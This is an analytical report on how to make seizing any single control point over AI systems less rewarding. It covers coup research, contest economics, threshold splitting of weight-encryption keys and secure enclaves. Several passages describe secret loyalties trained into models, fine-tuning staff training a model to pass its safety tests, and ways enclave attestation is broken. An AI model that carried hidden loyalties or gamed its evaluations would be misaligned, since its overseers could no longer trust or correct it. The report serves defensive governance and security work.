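# Lowering the payoff of seizing any single control point over AI

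## What a control point over AI is and why someone would seize it

A control point over AI is a person, key, facility, office or legal power whose holder can direct, copy, stop or destroy an important AI system. Examples include the file that stores a trained model, the building where the model runs, the committee that approves its training, a majority of its maker's voting shares, and the head of state who can give that maker orders. A handful of companies make the most capable systems, so there are few such points, and each is valuable to anyone who captures it, whether by theft, hacking, bribery, purchase or force.

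People can arrange control points so that capturing only one gains little. Bank vaults have long worked this way. Two employees each know half of the combination, so a robber who bribes one of them still cannot open the door. Doing the same for AI is harder, because an AI system has many more parts than a vault and different people control them.

### The parts of an AI system and who commands them

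Building a frontier system, one of the most capable AI models of the day, requires many thousands of specialised chips wired together in data centres. For example, Google has agreed to provide the AI company Anthropic with up to a million of Google's own chips and more than a gigawatt of capacity, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentator's newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

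During a training run, the chips process an enormous amount of text, code and images over weeks or months. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers to make the model's predictions slightly better. The final numbers are called the weights, and for practical purposes they are the model. They are stored in a file that fits on a few hard drives and that anyone with suitable chips and software can run.

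After that process, a model mostly continues whatever text it receives. In fine-tuning, staff train it further, on far less material, to follow instructions, refuse some requests and keep to a certain character. Some companies also publish a model spec, a document describing how the model should behave, and train the model towards it. Before each conversation, the model reads a text called the system prompt, which staff can rewrite in minutes without any training. Users reach the model through a service, the software that takes in a question, runs the model, filters and logs the exchange, and returns an answer.

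The company's own staff have direct access to most of this. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, said in an August 2025 podcast interview (AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*) that an insider plot would need the people who run fine-tuning, since they could add a stage without reporting it. If they can also read the code of the team that tests the model, they can train it to pass the tests. Davidson admits he doesn't know the companies' exact internal structure. Changing the system prompt takes even fewer people. Davidson gives the example of Elon Musk, who he says has altered the prompts of the chatbot Grok so that it promotes political views Musk likes.

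Directors and shareholders sit above the staff. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for selling shares to the public, on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that, under the filing's terms, seven people will hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. A separate trust elects most of the board, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Buying shares on the stock exchange would therefore give someone very little control, much less than capturing the founders' company or the trust.

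AI developers usually run their models on chips that belong to other companies. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over a decade to Amazon's cloud services and the chips it designs, and Amazon also sells its own business customers access to Anthropic's model, Claude, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists Google, Microsoft and SpaceX as other providers of computing to Anthropic, which now plans its own data centres as well, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A cloud operator can cut off power and access to the machines it hosts. A chip maker that hosts nothing has slower influence, because it decides who gets the next batch of processors but has much less control over those already installed.

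Governments stand outside this chain and can reach any part of it through export controls, licences, purchasing contracts and emergency powers.

### Four things a captor can gain

Captors can use a system, copy it, block others from it, or destroy it. Which of these they get depends on the control point.

Someone who corrupts a company's fine-tuning team can have the model altered to serve them secretly wherever customers have installed it, under the company's name. Someone who steals the weights gets a copy, which they can train to stop refusing requests and then run if they have enough chips. The theft is also permanent, because the owner cannot recall the file even after restoring security.

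Capturing an approval body gives a faction much less. Suppose a country requires a licence for every large training run and a faction takes over the licensing board. The faction can refuse its rivals and approve its friends, but it gains no weights or chips, so it gets no AI system to use. Its power is mostly to block, and governments hold the same power over models already in service. A US order of June 2026, for example, led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 for all its customers, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

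Destroying a control point appeals mainly to rivals. An attacker who burns down a data centre gains no AI, but the victim loses the chips and perhaps months of work, which may be enough if the attacker has a competing system. Backups of the weights elsewhere considerably reduce this gain. Unlike a bombing raid, an attack over a network can let the attacker use the target as well as destroy it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an automated military can give the attacker control of its forces as well as disable them.

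| Control point | Use | Copy | Block | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen copy of the weights | Yes, given enough chips | Yes | No | No |
| Fine-tuning team | Yes, wherever customers run the model | Often | New versions | Only with access to every backup |
| One data centre | Only with the weights and the skill to run them | If readable weights sit there | That site's share of the work | The building and its chips |
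| Body that approves training runs | No | No | Future models | No |
| Majority of voting shares | Yes, through new directors and managers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of state | Through law, contracts and the government's own AI | By legal order, if courts and staff comply | Yes | By force |

The payoff also depends on what whoever seizes the control point already has. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires working means of sensing, deciding and acting, with enough capacity to overcome obstacles. By that standard, a lone thief with a frontier model on a hard drive has rather little control, and far less than a cloud company or state with the same file and a data center full of chips.

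### Why AI could make seizure pay more

The largest gain from seizing a control point over AI would be control of a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, April 2025) describes how a few people might take one. It defines an AI-enabled coup as an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI where earlier plotters relied on people.

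Earlier plotters relied on many people. In a military coup, officers take key buildings and announce that they have won. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to argue that the decisive step is convincing the rest of the army that everyone else has already joined the coup, because soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. This is why plotters seize the radio station, and why a minority of the army can be enough. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on their power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. Both kinds of coup need cooperation afterwards. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back to a more democratic government because the country did not function well without everyone else's willing participation.

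Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI removes rulers' dependence on other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can stall and workers can strike, so even dictators have to keep enough of them content. If machines do those jobs, these refusals no longer matter. The argument concerns AI that outperforms top human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can operate robots as well as software. Forethought names three risk factors.

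One control point is an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leader. This can come about without anyone planning a coup. A president, as commander-in-chief, has a respectable reason to ask that military robots obey presidential orders, and designers working in a crisis may not specify what the robots should do when an order conflicts with the law. Seizing the office then becomes far more valuable, because whoever holds it no longer has to persuade anyone to carry out orders.

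Someone could also seize control through secret loyalty, a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group. A chief executive whose engineers are mostly AI systems could tell them to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, until one is running military equipment. Davidson told AXRP that loyalty in 10% of the machines might suffice if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. The possibility of secret loyalty makes the training process, and the small team that runs it, much more valuable than a company's revenue would suggest.

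The remaining factor is exclusive access. If everyone had equally strong AI, rival groups could check one another. Forethought expects access to be unequal, partly because costs are rising, AI research will speed up when AI does it, and governments may centralise development into one project. Access may also narrow inside each company. Staff researchers need the best models today, but they would not once AI replaced them, and a chief executive could demand an unmonitored version that never refuses. A group with exclusive access could plan a takeover with better advice than its opponents have, or hack an automated army it does not own.

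The factors reinforce one another. Openly loyal AI engineers are the obvious choice for planting secret loyalties, and exclusive access keeps outside auditors too weak to find those loyalties.

### How likely this is

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely an AI-enabled coup is. Davidson told AXRP that the chance of one in the United States was about 10%, but called the figure "very made up". Davidson gave a couple of the necessary steps perhaps a 40% chance each, which multiplies to 16%, then wondered whether the answer should be higher because a company and a president offer separate routes. *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Davidson, includes a 10% estimate over 30 years. These figures show little more than that one of the argument's own proponents thinks such a coup will probably not happen.

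Davidson raises some of the best doubts. An executive might balk at something so egregious, or governments might put checks in place before it becomes feasible. It might also be technically unworkable. An army will use hundreds of specialised systems from different contractors, some with human reviewers, rather than hand all its drones to one AI system, and it will already be on the lookout for foreign spies. Carrying a hidden loyalty through all of that might not work.

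Hadshar lists further doubts in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. AI's powers of persuasion or research may hit a low ceiling. Automated research may speed progress up only a little, in which case no developer gets far ahead. Legislatures, courts, voters and the press will fight for their own power if they can see what is happening. And someone plotting a coup has a reason not to rely on an AI they suspect has goals of its own. Hadshar still judges the risk high enough to be very concerning, though she co-wrote the coups report and so is not an independent judge of it. In *New 80k problem profile*, she says that the field has no consensus and that, among people who worry about deliberate power-seeking, some most fear a company chief and others a head of state.

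*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* reported no sign, as of November 2025, that AI let small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival. Models have improved a great deal since, so that observation is weaker evidence now. The case for rearranging control points would hold even without the risk of coups, because the same arrangements are also relevant to theft, sabotage and blackmail, which don't require superhuman AI.

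### Harder, riskier, or worth less

There are three ways to discourage someone from seizing a control point. Security measures such as guards, encryption and background checks make the attempt less likely to succeed. Punishment makes failing worse for whoever tries. The third way, and the subject of this report, is to design the system so that even someone who succeeds gains little.

A little arithmetic separates them. Let *V* be what the captor gains by succeeding, *p* the chance of success, *C* the penalty for failing, and *K* the cost of trying. On average the attempt pays when

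*pV* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *K*, that is, when *p* > (*C* + *K*) / (*V* + *C*).

Suppose the prize *V* is 100, the penalty for failure *C* is 20, and the cost of trying *K* is 5. The attempt is then worth making if the chance of success is above 21%. Doubling the penalty raises that threshold to 32%. Cutting the prize to 30 instead raises it to 50%, and once the prize is worth less than the cost of trying, even certain success wouldn't justify the attempt.

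By this formula, security and punishment may do little to deter a chief executive or a president, the people Forethought considers most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Their guards report to them, so *p* may be close to 1. The penalty term then almost vanishes, because a ruler who has won does not usually face trial, and the decision depends on whether *V* exceeds *K*.

Research on ordinary coups makes a similar distinction. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) fits a model to cross-country data and separately estimates the benefits of joining a successful coup, the strength of the regime, and the quality of potential participants' information. These separate estimates make it possible to distinguish policies that change how often people attempt coups from policies that change how often coups succeed. The data come from coups with human participants, so they support the distinction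 but don't quantify it for AI.

Lowering the payoff of seizing a control point deters only people who know the payoff is low and weigh their chances, and a fanatic may do neither. It still limits the damage if a fanatic seizes the control point, which a security barrier can't do once someone has broken through it. Forethought's recommendations combine both approaches. Information security strong enough to stop senior executives makes seizure harder. Sharing capabilities among several independent parties, buying military AI from more than one supplier, and preventing any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup all lower the payoff.

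Lowering the payoff of seizing one control point can raise the payoff of seizing another. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies makes a power grab by a company harder but may make one by an official easier. Reducing one of the four kinds of gain can likewise increase another. For example, if five officials must all approve before a system runs, someone who controls only one of them cannot use the system but gains the power to block it.

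## The arithmetic of dividing control

An attempt to seize a control point is worthwhile when *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the control gained, and *c* combines both cost terms of the earlier inequality. Dividing control among several people lowers *p*, because an attacker has to win over more people. It raises *c*, because anyone the attacker approaches may report the plot. If three people each have an independent 30% chance of reporting it, the plot stays secret only 34% of the time. Dividing control also lowers *V*, because one person's share is worth little alone.

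The inequality does leave something out. Attackers can raise *p* by spending more, and how much they will spend depends on *V*.

### How effort follows the prize

Economists study this with contest models, in which rivals spend effort on a prize and their spending sets each one's chance of winning. In the best-known model, which comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, an attacker who spends *a* against a defender who spends *d* wins with chance

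*p* = *a* / (*a* + *d*).

Each side keeps adding effort until one more unit would add less than one unit of expected winnings. If both value the prize at *V*, each puts in *V*/4, which is 25 for a prize of 100 and 10 for a prize of 40. With *n* equal rivals, each puts in (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², a standard result that follows from the more general formula in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022).

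Dividing control is meant to shrink the prize for anyone who seizes it while leaving it whole for the lawful owner. Tullock's formula also covers such unequal prizes. If the attacker values the prize at *A* and the defender at *D*, the attacker's chance of winning is *A*/(*A* + *D*). If both value it at 100, each spends 25 and the odds are even. If the attacker's prize falls to 25, the attacker spends only 4 and wins one time in five, and the defender can cut spending to 16.

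In Tullock's model, though, a smaller prize never stops attacks altogether. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this a crucial flaw. If neither side spends anything, the smallest effort lifts a player's chance from a half to certainty, so somebody always fights. Yet in the real world rivals sometimes leave each other alone, and the weaker side sometimes gives up. Hirshleifer proposed that success depends on the difference between the two efforts:

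*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*))),

where *k* measures how decisive a small advantage is. Starting from zero on both sides, the first unit of effort raises the attacker's chance by *k*/4 and is therefore worth *kV*/4. If *V* is no more than 4/*k*, that unit isn't worth its cost and neither side fights. With *k* at 0.04 the limit is a prize of 100. In another of Hirshleifer's examples one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66, and the second does best to spend nothing.

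Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to suit an open battlefield with full information, and the difference formula to suit conflicts with places to hide, poor information and tired winners. Plots against a company or a government look more like the second kind of conflict, which is encouraging. But the difference formula gives each side an even chance when neither spends anything. That fits two factions disputing an empty office better than a thief outside a guarded building, so the exact cut-off of 4/*k* shouldn't be applied to AI.

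Cutting *V* may also reduce effort less than either formula predicts. As Dickson and colleagues note, people often spend far less on large prizes than simple contest models predict, which economists call the Tullock paradox. They explain it by diminishing returns, meaning that the second half of a huge prize adds less satisfaction than the first. In one of their worked examples, effort grows with the prize raised to a power smaller than one. If that power is a half, cutting the prize to a quarter only halves the effort. Halving the prize would have little effect on someone who values half a country almost as much as a whole one.

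### What happened when coups paid less

Coups offer a rough test because outsiders have sometimes changed what a successful coup is worth. In the 1990s the European Union, and later the United States, began to withhold aid from regimes that took power in a coup and did not soon hold elections. With the Soviet Union gone, many coup leaders had no other donor to turn to. *A coup for democracy?* (Goemans 2014) describes research by Goemans and Nikolay Marinov, which found that elections then followed coups significantly faster and that there were fewer coups after 1992.

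Their explanation is that a plotter who must soon hold an election gains only the policies that the middle of the electorate wants, so only plotters who prefer those policies to the present government's still have a reason to act. The timing is what the inequality predicts, but it can't prove the explanation on its own, because many other things changed when the Cold War ended.

In Africa, the payoff of a coup has since grown again. The African Union's charter on democracy bars coup leaders from standing in the elections meant to restore constitutional order. *Coup d'état continues to surge* (Dersso and Shewadeg, 2025) argues that the ban denied plotters what they wanted most, recognition as legitimate rulers, until lax enforcement let them obtain it again. Chad's military council installed Mahamat Déby in 2021, and he ran for president in 2024 although the Union had ruled members of the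 council ineligible. General Brice Oligui Nguema, who seized power in Gabon in 2023, won an election in April 2025 with about 90% of the vote, and the Union lifted Gabon's suspension. Guinea's coup leader won an election that December, and the Union lifted Guinea's suspension the following month, according to Africa in Fact's *Coups and contradictions*.

Powell (2024), in *The Return of Military Regimes*, found that no African junta since 2021 had handed power to a civilian, even nominally. Between 1990 and 2017, as many as half of coups led within three years to something scholars could call a democracy. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025, often with crowds cheering in the streets. The wave began before the African Union's leniency towards Chad, which can therefore at most have prolonged it.

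The number of attempts is a better measure of whether a smaller prize deters plotters than the share that succeed. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models plotters who wait until their prospects justify the risk of hanging. The success rate, which is near one half, then reflects how plotters weigh risk against reward and is weak evidence about the regime. If the prize shrinks, plotters should wait for better odds, so fewer will try and a larger share of those who do will succeed.

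Dividing control over an AI system is only worthwhile if the system stays useful to its lawful owner. In Capozza's model, the risk of a coup vanishes once terror has made the state worthless, but such a state is also useless to its citizens. A deliberately broken AI system would be safe from capture in the same way.

### Limiting what an office can win or lose

Political scientists have a similar theory about control of government. In *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) argue that every successful constitution limits the stakes of power, which they call the limit condition. Powerful groups that feel threatened by the party in office tend to support action outside the constitution to protect themselves.

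Such groups act out of fear as much as greed, so *V* for a rival includes every loss that seizing the control point would prevent. A group that expects the next holder of a government's AI to shut it out for good has a reason to take control first, even if it has no wish to rule.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski models this calculation in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*. A coin toss decides who governs. The winner takes a share *x* of a pie, and the loser gets the rest and chooses whether to wait for the next toss or rebel. Suppose, for example, that the pie is worth 1 each term and each term counts for 80% as much as the one before, so that having the whole pie forever is worth 5. Rebels lose 0.3 by fighting and have an even chance of winning the whole pie forever. If they fail, they get nothing, so rebellion is worth 2.5 − 0.3 = 2.2.

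- If the winner takes 70%, a loser who waits gets 0.3 now and can expect 2 from later terms. That makes 2.3, and waiting is better.
- If the winner takes 95%, waiting is worth 2.05, and the loser rebels.
- If the winner takes 70% but can rig the coin to stay in office nine times out of ten, waiting is worth only 1.94, and the loser rebels again.

So an office can be worth fighting over because it gives its holder too much or because the holder never has to give it back. Przeworski (2019) writes in *How Democracy Works*, a chapter of *Crises of Democracy*, that elections keep the peace if something is at stake in them, but not too much. If nothing ever changes, people stop taking part.

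Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that a written limit on officials holds only if they find it in their own interest to respect it, which depends on citizens being able to act together against an official who oversteps. Similarly, a company's rule that three directors must sign an order restrains the chief executive only if the engineers would refuse an order with a single signature.

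The historical record fits the theory loosely. Most democratic constitutions fail, and Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, put the half-life of those adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years. The American constitution is the main exception. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that it had become self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery. For decades the slave states had relied on a balance with the free states that let them block laws against slavery. Weingast's *American Civil War Project* argues that by 1860 this balance had failed and the new Republican party directly threatened slaveholders' wealth. Eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded rather than accept the election result. The example is uncomfortable because the balance had kept the stakes low by protecting slavery. Rodriguez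 and Weingast accept that, in general, a constitution that lowers the stakes responds less to majorities.

It is also easy to conclude after a constitution has collapsed that the stakes must have been too high. Przeworski, moreover, doubts that written limits are what secure compliance. He argues in *Democracy as an equilibrium* (2005) that parties in rich countries comply with elections because they would lose too much by fighting, and that limits on what winners take arise without any constitution. In terms of the inequality, *c* then explains much of what Weingast attributes to a low *V*. The disagreement matters less for designing controls on AI than it might seem, since the two effects can work together.

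### Three holders out of five

A threshold scheme lets any *k* of *n* holders act together and gives a smaller group nothing. Cryptographers can split a key this way, and a company can write the same rule into its procedures. If an attacker captures each holder with chance *p*, independently of the others, the chance of capturing at least *k* of them is

P = Σ (*n* choose *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*.

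Here (*n* choose *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* holders out of *n*, and the rest is the chance that exactly those holders fall.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker must capture at least three of the five holders. If each holder has a 0.1 chance of being captured, independently of the others, the chance that the attacker captures exactly three is 10 × 0.001 × 0.81 = 0.0081, where 10 is the number of possible trios. Capturing exactly four adds 0.00045 and capturing all five adds 0.00001, for a total of about 0.0086. The owner loses the system if three or more holders lose their shares by accident, such as through a fire or a forgotten password. If each holder has a 0.05 chance of doing so, the same formula gives about 0.0012.

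| Arrangement | Attacker can use the system | Owner loses it by accident | Attacker can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1-of-5 | 0.41 | 0.0000003 | 0.00001 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.081 | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0086 | 0.0012 | 0.0086 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.0005 | 0.023 | 0.081 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00001 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Compared with a single holder, a 3-of-5 rule makes capture about 12 times less likely and accidental loss about 43 times less likely. Few security measures improve both. A 1-of-5 rule, which gives five people complete keys, protects very well against loss but makes capture four times as likely. A 5-of-5 rule nearly eliminates capture, but leaves the owner with an almost one in four chance of losing the system by accident.

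Under 3-of-5, seizing one share is useful only if the attacker also gets at least two of the other four, which has a chance of about 0.052 with the same numbers. If the whole system is worth 100, one share is therefore worth about 5. As in the earlier example, the attacker loses 5 by trying and another 20 if the attempt fails, so an attempt on a single holder is worthwhile only if it is about 99% certain to work, compared with 21% when one holder had full control.

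### Blocking needs fewer people as the threshold rises

To block a *k*-of-*n* scheme, an attacker has to capture *n* − *k* + 1 holders, which leaves fewer than *k*. That means one holder under 5-of-5, two under 4-of-5, and three under 3-of-5, where misuse also takes three. The numbers needed to misuse the system and to block it always add up to *n* + 1. With a fixed number of holders, each additional required signature therefore makes misuse harder and obstruction easier, so a strict rule helps an attacker who wants a ransom or a delay.

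The right threshold depends on how much worse misuse is than a lockout, in which the lawful owner can't reach the threshold. Suppose each holder is out of action 15% of the time, 10% through capture and 5% through accident. The owner is then locked out 2.7% of the time under 3-of-5, 16% under 4-of-5 and 56% under 5-of-5. If misuse is between 1 and about 17 times as bad as a lockout, 3-of-5 gives the lowest expected harm. Between about 17 and 870 times, 4-of-5 does, and above that, 5-of-5 does. A ratio in the hundreds doesn't seem absurd for weights that could help someone take over a country, but it does for routine approval of a software update.

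The effect of blocking also depends on what the holders are approving. If a system fails closed, stopping when approvals are missing, an attacker who blocks approval shuts it down. If holders must instead approve a shutdown, an attacker who blocks approval keeps the system running. An off switch therefore needs a much lower approval threshold than permission to run, but a lower threshold also leads to more false alarms and more sabotage.

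Governments face a similar tradeoff. In *How Democracy Works*, Przeworski reports data from Sebastian Saiegh covering 783 country-years, in which democratic legislatures passed 76% of the bills that executives proposed. Riots were more common where the legislature passed almost none of the executive's bills, and also where it approved whatever the executive proposed. Other differences between countries could explain the pattern, but it is a reason to doubt that more vetoes always make a system safer.

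Adding holders can make a system both harder to seize and harder to block. Under a 5-of-9 rule, an attacker must capture five holders either to use the system or to block it. With the same chances as before, the probability of each is about 0.0009, roughly a tenth of the figure for 3-of-5. These figures all assume that the captures are independent.

### One event that captures everyone

The holders rarely fail independently. Five holders may work for one employer, live under one government, or keep their shares on the same model of phone. Engineers call an event that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure, and nuclear engineers have spent decades estimating how often such failures happen.

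The simplest method in the handbook of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's chance of failure *Q* into an independent part, (1 − β)*Q*, and a shared part, β*Q*, which takes out the whole group. Let a tenth of the 0.1 capture risk be shared. One event with a chance of 0.01 then captures all five holders, and otherwise each falls independently with a chance of 0.09. The chance of capturing a 3-of-5 scheme becomes

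0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0063 ≈ 0.016,

nearly twice the earlier figure. For 5-of-5 it becomes about 0.010, a thousand times the earlier figure. No threshold can bring it below 0.01, because the shared event takes everyone however many signatures the rule requires. Going from four signatures to five lowers the risk of capture only from 0.0103 to 0.0100, while accidental loss becomes ten times likelier even if losses remain independent. Adding holders doesn't help much either. The 5-of-9 rule, so impressive before, now has a capture risk of about 0.0105.

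If only a hundredth of the capture risk is shared, the 5-of-5 figure drops to 0.001. So once a scheme has a few holders, making them more different from one another usually helps more than adding holders.

It is hard to judge how different key holders are from one another. The NRC handbook lists service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance as things that can link failures. It gives the example of the Sequoyah nuclear plant, which had both electric and steam-powered backup water pumps so that one fault would not stop them all. In 1998 the packing failed in both kinds, which had similar parts despite their different drives. Key holders in five countries who all install updates from one software company may likewise share a weakness.

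The beta-factor model is too pessimistic in one respect: it assumes that a shared event captures every holder. The NRC's models use a more detailed method, which estimates separately how often an event disables exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. Suppose the shared event captures only three of the five holders, perhaps because those three live in the same country. The 3-of-5 rule still has a capture risk of about 0.017, but 4-of-5 lowers it to about 0.002, and 5-of-5 to about 0.0001. Requiring more signatures continues to reduce the risk as long as the extra signers are people the event does not reach.

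Accidents have common causes too. If a tenth of each share's 0.05 risk of loss comes from a common cause, such as a software fault that erases every share, the chance of losing a 3-of-5 system rises from 0.0012 to about 0.006.

### Collecting the pieces one at a time

The figures so far cover a single period, after which an attacker has to start over. In practice, an attacker may have years and normally keeps any share already stolen.

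Suppose control is worth 100 to an attacker and requires any three of five shares. Each approach to a holder costs 10 and works half the time. If the attacker must win three chosen holders at the same moment, an attempt costs 30 and has a one in eight chance of success. Its expected return is 12.5, so it isn't worth making. If the attacker can keep each share and try again after a failure, each share takes two approaches on average, so three shares cost an average of 60. Dividing control has raised the cost, but the attack is still worthwhile. After two successes, the third share alone is worth the full 100, so the attacker may offer its holder a far larger bribe than the others got. Elected leaders exploit the same weakness when they dismantle the checks on their power one by one.

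An attacker's chance of success also grows over time. If each holder has a 10% chance of being captured each year and stays captured, the attacker has a 33% chance of holding three shares after five years and a 77% chance after ten.

The remedy is to replace the shares on a schedule. The holders receive new shares of the same key, and the old shares stop working and cannot be combined with the new ones, so an attacker who has collected two must start again. With yearly replacement, the attacker has to capture three holders within the same year, which lowers the chance of a successful attack over ten years from 77% to about 8%. With monthly replacement, the chance is below 0.1% if the yearly risk is spread evenly over the months.

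These gains apply to stolen copies, but a bribed holder will receive the new share and pass it on, so the scheme also has to replace the holders from time to time. Each replacement of the shares carries a risk, because every holder takes part at once and a flaw in the procedure could expose all the shares. New shares also do not help once an attacker has gathered enough old ones to copy the weights.

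## Splitting custody of model weights

A company can apply a threshold rule to a model's weights by encrypting the file and dividing the key among several holders. Someone who copies the encrypted file or captures a single holder still cannot run the model. This method is well understood and takes few resources. But chips cannot ordinarily run a model while it is encrypted, so much of the protection ends when the model starts running.

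### Dividing a key

The owner's computer picks a random key, typically 256 bits long, and encrypts the weights with it. It then splits the key into shares, sends each share to a different holder and erases the key. To load the model, staff ask the holders for their shares. Once enough holders have agreed and sent theirs, a machine rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights into its memory and starts the model.

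The usual way to split the key is a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It hides the key as the height of a straight line at *x* = 0 and gives each holder a different point on that line. Any two holders can work out the line and recover the key, but one holder cannot, because any number of lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that numbers wrap round after 10 as the hours on a clock do after 12, so 13 becomes 2. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

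*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11).

The three holders receive *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 2 (13 modulo 11) and *f*(3) = 5 (16 modulo 11). The holders of 10 and 2 can subtract their shares to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from *f*(1) gives the secret, *f*(0) = 10 − 3 = 7.

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The holder of 10 knows that the line has height 10 at *x* = 1, but a secret of 0 with a slope of 10 would fit, as would a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities. Because the slope is random, each is equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down. This depends on the wrapping, because in ordinary arithmetic with a positive slope, a share of 10 would show that the secret was below 10. Real systems wrap at a prime number larger than any possible key. If three holders must agree, the owner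 uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. For *k* holders, the owner uses a curve of degree *k* − 1.

The basic form of Shamir's method relies on the holders to submit their real shares. If the holder of 2 submits 3 instead, the machine calculates a slope of 4 and a secret of 6, which is the wrong key. A liar who sees the honest holder's share can still work out the true secret in private. Later versions prevent this by letting everyone check each share against published values. The basic method also requires trusting whoever creates the key, since that person's computer briefly holds all of it. Holders can avoid that by generating the key jointly, so that it doesn't exist in one place until someone uses it.

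Splitting the key that encrypts the weights is more practical than splitting the weights themselves, because a Shamir share is as large as the secret it protects. Anthropic describes its weights as running to several terabytes. Nine shares of a two-terabyte file would take up 18 terabytes, and the owner would have to remake them after every update. Nine shares of a 256-bit key take up only 288 bytes, and the owner can replace them in seconds. The owner can also store the encrypted file at any number of backup sites, since a thief can't read a copy without the key.

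Simply cutting the file into nine pieces would save space but lose both advantages. Losing one piece would cripple the model, and each holder would have some working layers, the successive stages of calculation that make up a model. Someone with chips and data could use those layers to get a head start on training the rest.

### A model must be decrypted to run

Chips use the unencrypted weights to compute each answer, so the weights stay unencrypted in memory for as long as the service runs, which may be months. The key holders control when the weights are loaded. After that, anyone who controls the machines may be able to read the memory and keep a copy, whether they are the data centre's operator, a hacker with an administrator's account or soldiers who have taken the building.

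A large service also runs the same model in many places, and a thief needs only one of them. If 40 sites each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance that at least one leaks is 33%. Requiring twenty signatures for the key instead of two does not change that figure.

The weights are exposed even earlier, during training. They keep changing throughout a run, so there is no finished file to split among custodians until the run ends. The developer and its cloud provider therefore have the model before any custodian receives a share.

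Dividing the key also does not stop someone from using a model through the normal service. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key. They used it to reach several models for about two weeks, including the then unreleased Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document. They did not get the weights, so Anthropic could still end their access, and it did so within 90 minutes of finding out.

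### Hiding a running model from its operator

The cheapest remedy is a secure enclave, protected hardware that runs code its operator cannot read or alter. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor. When an enclave starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software inside it and signs the fingerprint with this key, producing a proof called an attestation.

Each key holder checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches a program the holder has reviewed. The holder then encrypts its share of the key so that only this enclave can open it. The enclave rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory. Holders can also make their approval temporary by approving only software that erases the weights unless enough of them renew their consent every day.

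Enclaves slow a model down very little. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu et al., 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% on most typical queries and almost none with large models and long texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the graphics chip, not from the calculations.

But enclaves are much weaker against someone with physical access to the hardware. In *TEE.fail* (2025), American university researchers attached a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. With a signing key, an unprotected machine can pass as a protected one, and the holders will send it their shares. The data centre's owner could attach such a device, though a remote hacker couldn't. The chip maker also becomes a control point, because everyone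 relies on its signature.

Another remedy is to spread the layers over several sites so that no site has a full copy. Each site runs its own layers and passes the intermediate results on. Distance slows each conversation, because a model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and every token has to pass through all the layers. If half the layers are in Virginia and half in the Netherlands, each token requires a round trip across the Atlantic of roughly 80 milliseconds, which limits a single conversation to about 12 tokens a second. The sites can work on many conversations at once, so total output need not fall nearly as much.

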